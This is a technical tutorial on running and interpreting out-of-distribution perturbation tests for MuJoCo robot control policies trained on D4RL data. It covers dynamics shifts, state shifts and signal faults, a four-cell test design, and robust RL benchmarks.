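# Out-of-distribution perturbation tests for MuJoCo control policies: how to run them, read them and avoid being misled

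## The simulated robots, the recorded datasets and the standard test

Perturbation tests measure how a learned controller for a simulated robot, called a policy, performs when conditions differ from those in training. The policy maps what the robot observes to an action. A tester might make the robot heavier, add noise to its sensors or push it off balance, then compare the result with an undisturbed run. Much of this work uses the same few robots, simulated in a physics engine called MuJoCo, and a public collection of recorded robot behaviour called D4RL. D4RL comes with a standard test that involves no disturbance, and a perturbation test changes one part of that test.

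### The simulator and four of its robots

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a general-purpose physics engine that Google DeepMind maintains. It computes how a jointed body moves over the next few milliseconds, including the forces where a foot meets the ground, from a description of the body, its current positions and velocities, and the torques at its joints. Most researchers use it through Gymnasium, an open-source library from the nonprofit Farama Foundation, which packages each robot with a task, a reward and rules for ending an episode. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview lists eleven such environments. The task in four of them (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) is to move forward on legs.

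Hopper is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. As Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation sets out, the agent observes 11 numbers: the torso's height and tilt, three joint angles, and six velocities. It controls three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. No entry in the list gives the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, so altered physics reaches the agent only through the way its body moves. At every step the reward is

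$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where the 1 is a bonus for staying upright, $v_x$ is forward speed and the last term penalises large torques. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode.

The other three robots vary this design. The robot in Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* has a second leg and the same reward formula. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes a two-dimensional running animal with one front and one back leg. Its reward has no bonus for staying upright and a much larger torque penalty. Ant is a four-legged robot in three dimensions, and its reward also subtracts a penalty for strong contact forces, according to Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation. The figures below are for version 5 of the environments, which the Farama Foundation recommends.

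| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers observed | 11 | 17 | 17 | 105 |
| Torques controlled | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Bonus per step for staying up | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Weight of the torque penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Simulated time per step | 0.008 s | 0.008 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
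| Episode ends early if | torso height falls to 0.7 m, or tilt reaches 0.2 rad | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt reaches 1 rad | never | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m |

(Hopper and Ant also stop if the simulated state takes on absurd values, which rarely matters unless the physics has broken down.)

Simulated time per step differs between robots. A thousand steps is 8 seconds for Hopper and 50 seconds for HalfCheetah, so a ten-step push lasts about six times as long for HalfCheetah.

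These robot models date from around 2012, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement calls them unrealistic compared with real robots. Researchers still use them because hundreds of papers already have, which makes results easy to compare.

### What a fall costs

The termination rules in the last row of the table have a large effect on test results. Hopper's episode ends once its torso tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Walker2d can lean to about 57 degrees before its episode ends. Ant has no tilt limit, so it can roll onto its back and continue as long as its torso stays within the height range. HalfCheetah always runs for the full 1,000 steps, whatever position it lands in.

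Percentage drops in return are hard to compare across robots, because an episode ends when Hopper tips past its limit but continues when HalfCheetah stumbles. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) reports average returns of 3,234 for Hopper and 12,135 for HalfCheetah under the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, or about 3.2 and 12.1 per step over a full 1,000-step episode. If a shove at step 200 tips Hopper past its limit, the return is about 650, a loss of 80%. If the same shove makes HalfCheetah stumble and earn nothing for 50 steps before it is running again, it loses about 600, or 5%. HalfCheetah's policy may be no better at absorbing a shove, since the smaller loss depends on having time to recover. If it never got going again, it would lose about as much as Hopper.

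The bonus for staying upright also distorts the figures. A Hopper that stood still for the whole episode would get a return of about 1,000, nearly a third of the SAC agent's. After a disturbance, a middling return can mean slow hopping, standing, or fast hopping followed by a fall. Episode length and distance travelled distinguish these cases.

Falls also affect what an agent learns. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes termination, where the robot reaches a final state such as a fall, from truncation, where the time limit ends the episode. A terminal state has a value of zero because no reward can follow it, as Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains, but a robot still running at step 1,000 could have continued. Training code that confuses the two teaches the agent that reaching the time limit is as bad as falling. D4RL therefore stores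 a separate flag for each. Because the simulator stops when Hopper's torso tilts past 11 degrees, Hopper data contain no states beyond that angle except at the final step of a failed episode.

### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Fu and colleagues write as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \rho_0, \gamma)$. For Hopper, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (all possible positions and velocities) and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions (all permitted torques). $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The simulator's physics determines these probabilities, which are called the transition dynamics. $R(s,a)$ is the reward, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next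 state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P, \rho_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Testers usually add up the raw rewards of an episode without discounting. The simulator's only randomness in these environments is small noise in the starting state. For Hopper and Walker2d, this noise shifts each starting position and velocity by at most 0.005, so every episode begins with the robot standing almost exactly upright.

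### Learning from a fixed dataset

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes what happens and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must produce a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state, without trying anything out. This is useful for tasks such as driving or medical treatment, where trial and error is expensive or irresponsible. It is difficult because, as Tucker and Levine (2020) explain in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, improving on the recorded behaviour means choosing different actions, and the data may not show where those actions lead.

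Many algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For each recorded transition, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The dataset contains $s'$, but it may contain no example of $a'$ in that state, in which case $Q(s',a')$ is a neural network's guess. Guesses err in both directions, and the policy favours actions with high estimates, so it picks out the errors that happen to be too high. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 100 and the estimates range from 80 to 120. The policy chooses the one at 120, and the inflated figure then feeds into the estimates for earlier states. An online agent would try that action, get 100 and correct itself. An offline agent has no way to find out. Fu and colleagues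 note that on data from an expert the estimates can even diverge, growing without limit.

Conservative methods are designed to prevent this. Some, such as BEAR (bootstrapping error reduction), keep the learned policy close to the actions in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead learns a deliberately low estimate of a policy's return. Tucker and Levine describe it as assuming that an action with no good outcome on record is probably bad.

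The difference shows up in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, who trained several methods on data from half-trained SAC agents. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. SAC itself, run offline with no correction, scored −4.3 on HalfCheetah, 6.0 on Walker2d and 0.8 on Hopper. In the same order, BEAR scored 41.7, 59.1 and 52.1, and behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, scored 36.1, 9.9 and 29.0. BEAR therefore did much better than behavioural cloning on Walker2d and Hopper, but only a little better on HalfCheetah.

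Conservatism in this sense protects against unfamiliar actions. The low estimates are based on the transition dynamics that produced the data, so they don't account for a heavier torso or a slippery floor. Training also provides little information about states far from any in the dataset, because the algorithm fits its estimates at recorded states. A conservative policy may still handle such conditions well, but that needs a separate test.

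### The D4RL locomotion datasets

Fu and colleagues released D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning) in 2020. Its tasks include mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and traffic control. The locomotion tasks use three robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with four kinds of dataset for each. In the main results, Ant appears only as a robot that walks through mazes.

| Dataset | How Fu and colleagues made it | Recorded transitions |
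|---|---|---|
| random | Ran a policy with random, untrained network weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | Trained SAC online, stopped early, then ran the half-trained policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | Kept everything the agent had experienced in training up to the medium level | Hopper 200,920; HalfCheetah 101,000; Walker2d 100,930 |
| medium-expert | Mixed equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour | 2,000,000 |

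The sizes are those of the original release. Later in 2020 the maintainers released a second version, v2, which fixed Hopper's performance and the stored positions and velocities, according to the Farama Foundation's README for D4RL. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version produced them.

For perturbation testing, the range of states in a dataset matters as much as the skill of the policies that collected it. Medium data come from one policy repeating roughly the same gait. Medium-replay data are five to ten times smaller, but they come from a long series of changing policies, including early ones that could barely move, so they should contain more stumbles and odd postures. The same shove can therefore put a robot into a state that is in one policy's training data but not in another's.

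### The standard test

In the standard test, researchers train a policy on one dataset, run it in the simulator that produced the data from the usual starting position until the episode ends, and add up the rewards. They repeat this over many episodes and average the totals. Fu and colleagues also averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Researchers then usually convert the average to the 0-to-100 scale. In a typical set of results from robomimic, a code library for robot learning, four offline methods earned average returns between 1,729 and 2,059 on the v2 Hopper-medium data.

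Fu and colleagues chose simulation because methods that estimate a policy's performance from recorded data alone were not reliable enough, and trials on real equipment are hard to standardise.

Different versions of the same simulator or environment can affect test results. The robomimic developers found that a few of their HalfCheetah results differed from published ones and suspected that the cause was their newer version of mujoco-py, the software that links Python programs to MuJoCo. Walker2d is a clearer case. In versions 2 to 4 of the environment, the right foot had a friction value of 0.9 and the left foot 1.9, but version 5 sets both to 1.9. A policy trained on D4RL's Walker2d data and tested in version 5 therefore faces an unintended dynamics shift, a change in the transition dynamics.

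That mismatch matters in practice because D4RL is no longer under development. Farama Foundation's *Announcing Minari* (2023) set out a plan to replace it with Minari, a newer library of offline datasets. The notice in D4RL's repository, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, rules out further updates and directs users to Minari and Gymnasium-Robotics. Another version of the notice also directs them to Gymnasium for the environments.

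Minari replaces D4RL's locomotion datasets with newly made ones. Farama Foundation's *D4RL* group in Minari reproduces the maze, kitchen and robot-hand datasets, but Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d appear only in a separate group. Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Hopper* listing has simple, medium and expert levels, with no equivalent of random or medium-replay. "Medium" also means something different in Minari. Kallinteris trained the policy for the new HalfCheetah medium set with a different algorithm, TQC, for six million steps, and in *Medium* describes it as running fast and never falling over. Scores on Minari's and D4RL's medium data are therefore results on different problems.

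The new sets also reflect the termination rules. The HalfCheetah data contain 1,000,000 steps in exactly 1,000 episodes. The lowest-level Hopper set, which Kallinteris describes in *Simple* as slow hopping that stays mostly upright, contains 999,206 steps in 1,952 episodes, an average of about 512 steps per episode against a limit of 1,000.

### What the standard test leaves out

The standard test keeps body masses, friction and joint properties at the nominal values used when the data were recorded, so the score doesn't measure how a policy performs when $P$ changes. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for that purpose. It runs Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and two other MuJoCo robots under altered physical parameters to test whether policies perform well in the worst case.

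The starting states are equally narrow. The Hopper always begins upright, to within 0.005 on every coordinate, so it never has to recover from a bad start. It may still drift into states missing from the dataset, because the learned policy acts differently from the one that made the recordings, but the standard test doesn't control or measure how far it drifts. The policy also receives exact values from the simulator for every joint angle and velocity, and the torques it requests reach the joints without delay, noise or motor failure.

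## Deciding which failure the test should reveal

A tester can change any of the three things the standard test holds fixed: the physics, the starting states, and the signals between robot and policy. A policy may perform well under one change and badly under another, so the tester has to decide beforehand which weakness to look for.

### Physics, states and signals

In a dynamics shift, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state than it did in training. For example, a Hopper with a heavier torso accelerates less under the same torque. In a state shift, the physics stays the same, but the robot encounters states that the training data rarely or never contain, such as when Hopper starts at a tilt of 0.15 radians instead of almost upright. In a signal fault, the physics also stays the same, but the policy receives a wrong reading, or the motors receive a different command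 from the one the policy issued.

In the table, $P_0$ stands for the nominal dynamics and a tilde marks whatever the tester has disturbed.

| Change | What happens at a step | Example for Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics shift | $s' \sim \tilde P(\cdot \mid s,a)$, with $\tilde P \neq P_0$ | Heavier torso |
| State shift | $s' \sim P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)$, with $s$ rare or absent in the data | Start at a tilt of 0.15 rad |
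| Signal fault, sensors | $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)$, with $\tilde s \neq s$ | Noise on the joint angles |
| Signal fault, motors | $s' \sim P_0(\cdot \mid s,\tilde a)$, with $\tilde a \neq a$ | One motor gives 80% of the requested torque |

Published schemes differ in how they classify perturbations. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates disturbances of the observation, the action and the environment. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has six categories, including delays and changes of scene. Neither scheme has a separate category for unfamiliar states.

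Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, count a change in the starting states as a shift. They treat any later change in the visited states as a consequence, including the gap between an offline dataset and the states its policy reaches, because that gap can appear while every part of the environment stays the same. The term "state shift" covers both kinds of change, but a tester can use the distinction to decide what to set (the starting states) and what to measure (the visited states).

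Motor faults are a borderline case between changes in the dynamics and signal faults. Wibowo and colleagues class noise on the action as a change in the dynamics, because their action $a$ is the command before noise is added. Chen and colleagues define the dynamics by the action that the motors execute, so under their definition the same noise is a signal fault. Both definitions are consistent, but a reader comparing two papers needs to know which definition each paper uses.

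The type of disturbance can greatly change the result. Gu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common online algorithm) to train a HalfCheetah policy without noise. In a table by Wibowo and colleagues, the policy's return falls from 5,751 to 901 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the observations, and to 3,790 with noise of the same standard deviation on the actions. Equal standard deviations don't make the two disturbances equally severe, so this is weak evidence that sensors matter more than motors, but it does show that neither test could have replaced the other.

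When Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods under separate disturbances, the kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. One method built to withstand corrupted observations also came first under corrupted actions.

### The robust objective and the problem of unseen states

Researchers who want a policy to withstand altered physics usually start from the robust objective:

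$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ J(\pi; P).$$

Here $J(\pi; P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set, such as all versions of Hopper with a torso between 3 and 5 kilograms. The inner minimum is a given policy's worst expected return over the dynamics in $\mathcal{P}$, and the outer maximum selects the policy for which that worst return is highest. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same objective but takes the minimum over observations, actions or rewards, so it can also describe signal faults.

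Suppose one policy scores 3,000 with a light torso, 3,200 with the nominal one and 400 with a heavy one, while another scores 2,000, 2,100 and 1,900. The second policy is better under the robust objective because its worst result is 1,900. Domain randomisation trains across randomly drawn physical parameters to maximise the average score, and by that measure the first policy is better, at 2,200 against 2,000. Both criteria are valid, but a test should report the quantity that matters for the intended use.

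The objective also doesn't specify when the imagined adversary chooses the dynamics. In the static version, it chooses once for the whole episode, as when a robot carries the same load throughout. In the dynamic version, it chooses again at every step, after the policy has acted. The two versions lead to the same solution if the adversary's options in each state don't depend on its choices elsewhere, a condition called rectangularity. Zouitine and colleagues point out that most realistic problems don't meet this condition. For example, a torso that is heavy in mid-air is also heavy on landing. Training against a step-by-step adversary may therefore prepare a policy for a robot whose mass keeps changing, and make it perform somewhat worse on a robot whose mass is unknown but constant.

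Generalising to unseen states is a different problem. It involves one environment, $P_0$, and no minimum over alternatives. The difficulty is that the data cover only part of the state space, and the policy must still act sensibly in the rest. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) measures this by comparing the policy's actions with those of an optimal policy $\pi^*$:

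$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\left[(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\right].$$

The distribution $d$ can be the training data, held-out data from the same source, or the states that the policy visits when it runs. Only the visited states can differ systematically from the recorded ones.

In the experiment, policies trained offline on six D4RL tasks (two mazes, a kitchen and three robot-hand tasks) continued learning online, with pre-trained experts serving as $\pi^*$. In many of the tasks, the error on visited states fell while the error on training and held-out data stayed flat. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of performance. This suggests that the offline policies had little left to gain on states like those in their data, and that their actions in other states were limiting their performance. None of the six tasks was Hopper, Walker2d or HalfCheetah, so the experiment did not measure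 the size of the effect on those robots.

A policy can reach unfamiliar states without being pushed. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how this happens even to a policy that learned from perfect recorded actions. A small error takes the robot slightly outside the data, where the policy is less accurate, so it makes more errors and may not get back. Suppose a robot in familiar states has a one in 10,000 chance of making that first error at each step of a 1,000-step episode. If each error causes only one bad step, the average is 0.1 bad steps per episode. If the robot never returns to familiar states and every later step is bad, the average is about 50, and doubling the length of the episode nearly quadruples it.

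A pure test of this ability changes the training data but not the simulator. In *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023) removed regions of the state space from a navigation dataset, including the region around the goal. The policy then had to move through states that were missing from its training data.

### A one-dimensional example

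A robot with a single coordinate is enough to separate the two abilities. Let $x$ be its displacement from the target position, and let each action move it according to

$$x' = x + b\,a,$$

where $b$ is the distance that one unit of action moves it. In training, $b$ equals $b_0$. The policy $a = -x/b_0$, which can be called the full policy, then gives

$$x' = \left(1 - \frac{b}{b_0}\right)x.$$

With $b = b_0$ the bracket is zero, so the robot returns to the target in one step from any displacement. With $b = 1.5\,b_0$ the bracket is −0.5. The robot overshoots, but the error halves each time: 0.8, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1. With $b = 2.5\,b_0$ the bracket is −1.5 and the error grows: 0.8, −1.2, 1.8, −2.7. The full policy converges for any $b$ between 0 and $2b_0$.

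Suppose the training data contained only displacements up to 1. A cut-off policy acts exactly like the full policy within that range and outputs $a = 0$ beyond it. From $x = 0.8$ with $b = 1.5\,b_0$, it recovers as the full policy does, because the robot never leaves the training range. From $x = 2$, it outputs zero, so the robot stays at 2 even under nominal physics.

A gentle policy has the same cut-off but uses half the action within the range, $a = -x/(2b_0)$. It is slower under nominal physics, where the error halves at each step instead of vanishing. But with $b = 2.5\,b_0$, each step multiplies the error by −0.25, so the gentle policy recovers where the full policy diverges.

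| Policy | $b_0$, from 0.8 | $b_0$, from 2 | $1.5\,b_0$, from 0.8 | $2.5\,b_0$, from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Diverges |
| Cut-off | Recovers | Stays at 2 | Recovers | Sticks at −1.2 |
| Gentle | Recovers | Stays at 2 | Recovers | Recovers |

The full policy passes the state test and fails the severe dynamics test, and the gentle policy does the reverse. Running only the mild dynamics test, at $1.5\,b_0$ from 0.8, would reveal no fault in any of the three policies.

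The same example can include signal faults. If the sensor always reads $c$ too high, the full policy under nominal physics brings the robot to $-c$ and holds it there, because the sensor reading at that position matches the target. If the motor multiplies every command by 1.5, the robot moves exactly as it would with $b = 1.5\,b_0$, so it is impossible to tell that motor fault from a change in the physics by looking only at the robot's positions.

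### Why the two shifts mix in practice

At $2.5\,b_0$, the cut-off policy sticks at −1.2. The altered physics moved the robot outside the familiar range, and the policy had no useful action for the state the robot reached. The shift in physics and the resulting shift in state both contributed to the failure, although the tester changed only the physics.

A heavier torso may likewise make Hopper land lower and lean further than it ever did in the data. The return may then fall because the policy's torques no longer suit the body in familiar postures, or because the policy chooses poor torques in unfamiliar ones. The total return doesn't separate these causes, so the tester also needs to record which states the robot visited. An unusual starting state doesn't change the physics, so a tester can study a state shift on its own, but can isolate a dynamics shift only if the robot stays within familiar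 states.

Pushes are harder to classify. While the force acts, the same state and action lead to a different next state, which is a dynamics shift. Once it stops, the physics is nominal again, but the robot may be in a state missing from the policy's training data. Robust RL benchmarks treat pushes as dynamics shifts. Zouitine and colleagues include forces on Hopper's foot among their uncertainty sets, alongside mass and friction, and Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues classify outside interventions under the environment's dynamics. A researcher studying offline policies might instead use the same push to put the robot in an unseen state.

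The duration of the push usually determines which description fits better. A force that an adversary chooses at every step is mainly a dynamics shift. A shove lasting ten steps out of a thousand is mainly a state shift, and the policy's behavior afterwards is the interesting part. To resolve any remaining ambiguity, the tester can save the robot's positions and velocities when the force stops, then start a new episode from them under nominal physics, where any failure is a failure to recover from that state.

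### When a policy needs memory

A policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ responds only to the current state. This is enough under nominal physics with accurate sensors, because the current state then contains everything that affects what happens next. When the physics is altered, the state may leave out something relevant. Hopper's policy, for example, doesn't observe mass, so a heavy Hopper and a light one can produce identical observations, and the policy has to respond to both in the same way.

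*Contextualize Me* (2022) shows that, for two physical settings, either one policy is optimal in both or there is at least one "conflict state" in which the optimal policies differ. Conflict states are common and often harmless. In the one-dimensional example, the fastest action is $-x/b_0$ in one setting and $-x/(1.5\,b_0)$ in the other, so every displacement except zero is a conflict state. Yet the full policy recovers in both settings and is only a little slow in one.

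Reversing the motor is much worse. Let $b$ be either $b_0$ or $-b_0$, with the robot at $x = 1$. Any action that brings the robot closer to the target in one setting drives it further away in the other. A policy without memory must take the same action in both settings, so it cannot bring the robot closer in both. A policy with memory can try $a = -1/b_0$ and observe the result. If the displacement has doubled to 2, the motor runs backwards, and the action $2/b_0$ brings the robot to the target on the next step.

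Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, reach a similar conclusion using a navigation problem where the setting determines the goal's location. If the possible goals overlap, an agent that doesn't know the setting can head for the overlap and lose very little. If the goals don't overlap, the agent has to visit them one after another, and its average performance can be arbitrarily poor. Their formal result covers only this problem, but they expect the idea to apply more widely, and their experiments support that.

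Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, tested the difference across simulated control tasks. They call physical settings overlapping if one policy can do well in all of them without memory or knowledge of the setting, and non-overlapping if every such policy must do clearly worse than is possible in at least one. Most of their non-overlapping tasks reverse the motors or swap the control channels. Scores run roughly from 0 to 1.

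| Method | Overlapping settings | Non-overlapping settings |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent agent, with memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Benad and colleagues' method, which infers the setting from recent steps | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Memory made almost no difference where the settings overlapped and a large difference where they didn't. The recurrent agent also had far more parameters than the others and used a different learning algorithm, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Benad and colleagues class their Hopper and Walker tasks, which vary gravity and motor strength, as overlapping. Under moderate changes like these, a policy without memory has a fair chance of succeeding, and you can learn something from a failure about how it was trained.

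For more drastic changes, the tester should first find out whether any memoryless policy could pass. One way is to train a single memoryless policy on both physical settings at once. If it does well in both, the test is fair to policies without memory. If it fails in one, while policies trained separately in each setting succeed, the likely cause is missing information, and the remedy is to give the policy memory or a direct measurement of the physics.

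### A four-cell design

Altered physics can put the robot in unfamiliar states, so a single disturbed test often leaves the cause of a failure unclear. A better design tests all four combinations of starting state (well represented in the policy's training data or not) and physics (nominal or altered). Sensors and motors work normally throughout, so that signal faults don't affect the results.

For Hopper, the familiar starts could be states drawn from the recorded data, and the unfamiliar ones could have a lean (within Hopper's tilt limit) and a backward velocity that are absent from the data. The altered physics could make the torso 50% heavier. The tester runs both sets of starts under the normal and the altered physics. Each row below is a possible pattern of results.

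| Familiar start, nominal physics | Unfamiliar start, nominal physics | Familiar start, altered physics | Unfamiliar start, altered physics | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Good | The policy copes with both changes at these strengths, or the changes were too mild |
| Good | Poor | Good | Poor | It copes with the new physics but not with unfamiliar states |
| Good | Good | Poor | Poor | It copes with unfamiliar states but not with the new physics |
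| Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | It has both weaknesses, or the new physics drives it into unfamiliar states |
| Good | Good | Good | Poor | It copes with either change alone but not with both |
| Poor | Any | Any | Any | It has not learned the task, so the other cells mean little |

Of the one-dimensional policies at $2.5\,b_0$, the gentle policy produces the pattern in the second row, the full policy the third, and the cut-off policy the fourth. With the cut-off policy, the altered physics did drive the robot into an unfamiliar state.

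If a real Hopper policy shows the fourth pattern, the tester can examine the states recorded from the familiar starts under altered physics. If the robot falls while its postures still resemble the training data, the policy's actions probably don't suit the new physics. If it drifts well outside that data before falling, unfamiliar states are probably part of the cause. The tester could also retrain the policy on broader data from the nominal environment and repeat the test. An improvement under altered physics would also suggest that unfamiliar states contributed to the falls, although new data can change a policy in other ways too.

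The fifth pattern may have a mechanical cause. Hopper's maximum torque may be enough to keep a heavy torso hopping or to right a leaning light one, but too little to right a leaning heavy one. In that case no policy would pass. A specialist policy trained under the altered physics, from the same unfamiliar starts, shows roughly what is achievable. Without that reference, a poor score in the last cell could reflect the robot's physical limits rather than a flaw in the policy.

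Results are rarely as clear as "good" and "poor", so it helps to calculate whether the combined loss equals the sum of the two separate losses. Suppose the four average returns, in the table's order, are 3,000, 1,800, 2,000 and 400. Unfamiliar starts alone lower the return by 1,200 and altered physics alone lowers it by 1,000, so additive losses would leave 800. The observed return is 400, so the combination does extra damage. This calculation is unreliable near the bottom of the scale, because if either change alone makes the robot fall almost at once, the combination can't lower the return much further.

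Each combination of disturbances did more harm than any of its parts alone when Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline robust methods. On Hopper they combined physical changes, motor changes, outside forces and delays, and on an arm that pushes objects they used a different mixture. Both methods fell below half their undisturbed score. Those tests didn't vary how familiar the starting states were, so they are a reason to run the fourth cell, but they can't be used to predict its result.

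A state can be familiar to one policy and unfamiliar to another, so a tester comparing policies trained on different datasets has to choose familiar and unfamiliar starts separately for each dataset. The tester can also run every policy from a common set of starts to see which does better from identical positions.

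## Changing the robot's physics: parameters, ranges and adversaries

A tester changing the robot's physics has to decide which parameters to change, how far to change them, whether to keep them constant during an episode, and how to choose the settings to test. Different choices can reverse the ranking of the same policies.

### What to change

The usual choices are mass, friction, gravity, actuator strength and limb length. Some of these overlap more than their names suggest. A jointed robot moves according to

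$$M(q)\,\ddot q + c(q,\dot q) + g(q) = \tau + J(q)^\top f,$$

where $q$ holds the joint positions, $M$ is the robot's inertia, $c$ collects the forces that arise from its own motion, $g$ is the pull of gravity, $\tau$ is the motor torques and $J^\top f$ is the effect of the ground pushing back. Suppose every part of the robot becomes $k$ times heavier. All three terms on the left grow by a factor of $k$, and so do the ground forces. Dividing by $k$ gives back the original robot with torques of $\tau/k$. Doubling every mass is therefore nearly the same test as halving the strength of every motor, and a researcher who reports both has not tested two separate abilities. (The match is only approximate in MuJoCo, where joints can have damping and inertia of their own that don't grow with the masses.)

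Increasing gravity changes only $g$, so the robot weighs more but is no harder to swing or accelerate sideways. Adding mass only to the torso also moves the robot's centre of mass. Lengthening a limb changes the geometry, so the same joint angles put the foot somewhere else. If MuJoCo computes the limb's mass from its shape and density, the longer limb is also heavier.

Two features of MuJoCo can spoil such a test without producing an error message. A body's mass and rotational inertia are separate entries in the model, so a script that changes only the mass makes the body heavier but no harder to spin. When two surfaces touch, MuJoCo by default uses the higher of their friction values, so if a foot has friction 1.9, lowering the floor's friction from 1.0 to 0.5 does nothing. Before running any policy, it is sensible to print the altered values and replay the same sequence of torques in the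 original and altered simulators. If the motions are identical, the change had no effect.

### Ranges, timing and sampling

The effect of changing a parameter such as mass depends on its ratio to the nominal value, so it usually makes sense to space the test values by ratio. Testing at 0.5, 0.71, 1, 1.41 and 2 times the nominal value keeps that value in the middle and covers lighter and heavier robots equally.

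The tester then decides whether the values stay fixed for a whole episode or vary during it to represent wear, a shifting load or a change of surface.

The three common ways to pick the settings are random draws, a grid and an adversary. Random draws take little compute and give a fair estimate of average performance, but they can miss a small dangerous region. If the robot falls in 1% of the range, 100 random draws miss that region 37% of the time. A grid tests every policy on the same settings and gives both an average and a worst case, but the number of settings grows quickly. With ten values per parameter, three parameters need 1,000 settings and five need 100,000. An adversary is a second learner that controls the disturbance and is rewarded by the amount the robot loses. It concentrates on each policy's weak points, but different policies then face different settings, and a badly trained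 adversary makes a policy look better than it is.

### From RARL to shared benchmarks

Much of the current practice goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which trains the policy together with an adversary that pushes the robot at every step. For Hopper, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. The tests instead changed torso mass and friction.

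That test is still in use. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, separately and together. They used the same parameters as Pinto and colleagues to avoid picking ones that happened to favour their own method, which makes an already trained policy more cautious by planning against pessimistic predictions. Reusing an established test does guard against that, but methods developed over the past decade may have adapted to those two parameters. On Reacher, a simulated arm, Herremans and colleagues changed the joint damping and the gear ratio, which sets how much torque a motor command produces.

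M2TD3, which Tanabe, Sato and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets an adversary control the physical parameters. It builds on TD3, an ordinary online algorithm. As Zouitine and colleagues describe it, M2TD3 learns a value function $Q(s,a,p)$ that takes the physical parameters $p$ as an extra input. Training alternates between adjusting the adversary's choice of $p$ to lower this value and adjusting the policy's action to raise it. The policy receives only the state as input.

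Until 2024, researchers mostly built their own test environments, which made results hard to compare. RRLS then supplied common parameter ranges and a common grid. Its scripts can change masses and friction but not gravity, motor strength or limb length. A separate group of settings applies RARL-style forces between −3 and 3 units to chosen body parts.

Robust-Gymnasium (2025) covers more kinds of change and allows them at every step, once per episode or at intervals. In one of its Ant tasks, Gu and colleagues draw the initial gravity from between 9.81 and 19.82 m/s², roughly one to two times Earth's, and then vary it along a sine wave, together with the wind. A Hopper task varies torso length between 0.3 and 0.5 and foot length between 0.29 and 0.49 in the same way. OMPO, a method built for changing dynamics, did markedly worse on both tasks than in unchanging environments. But OMPO was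 trained and tested with these disturbances, so the experiment measured how well it learns while the physics varies, not how well a policy handles changes that were absent from its training.

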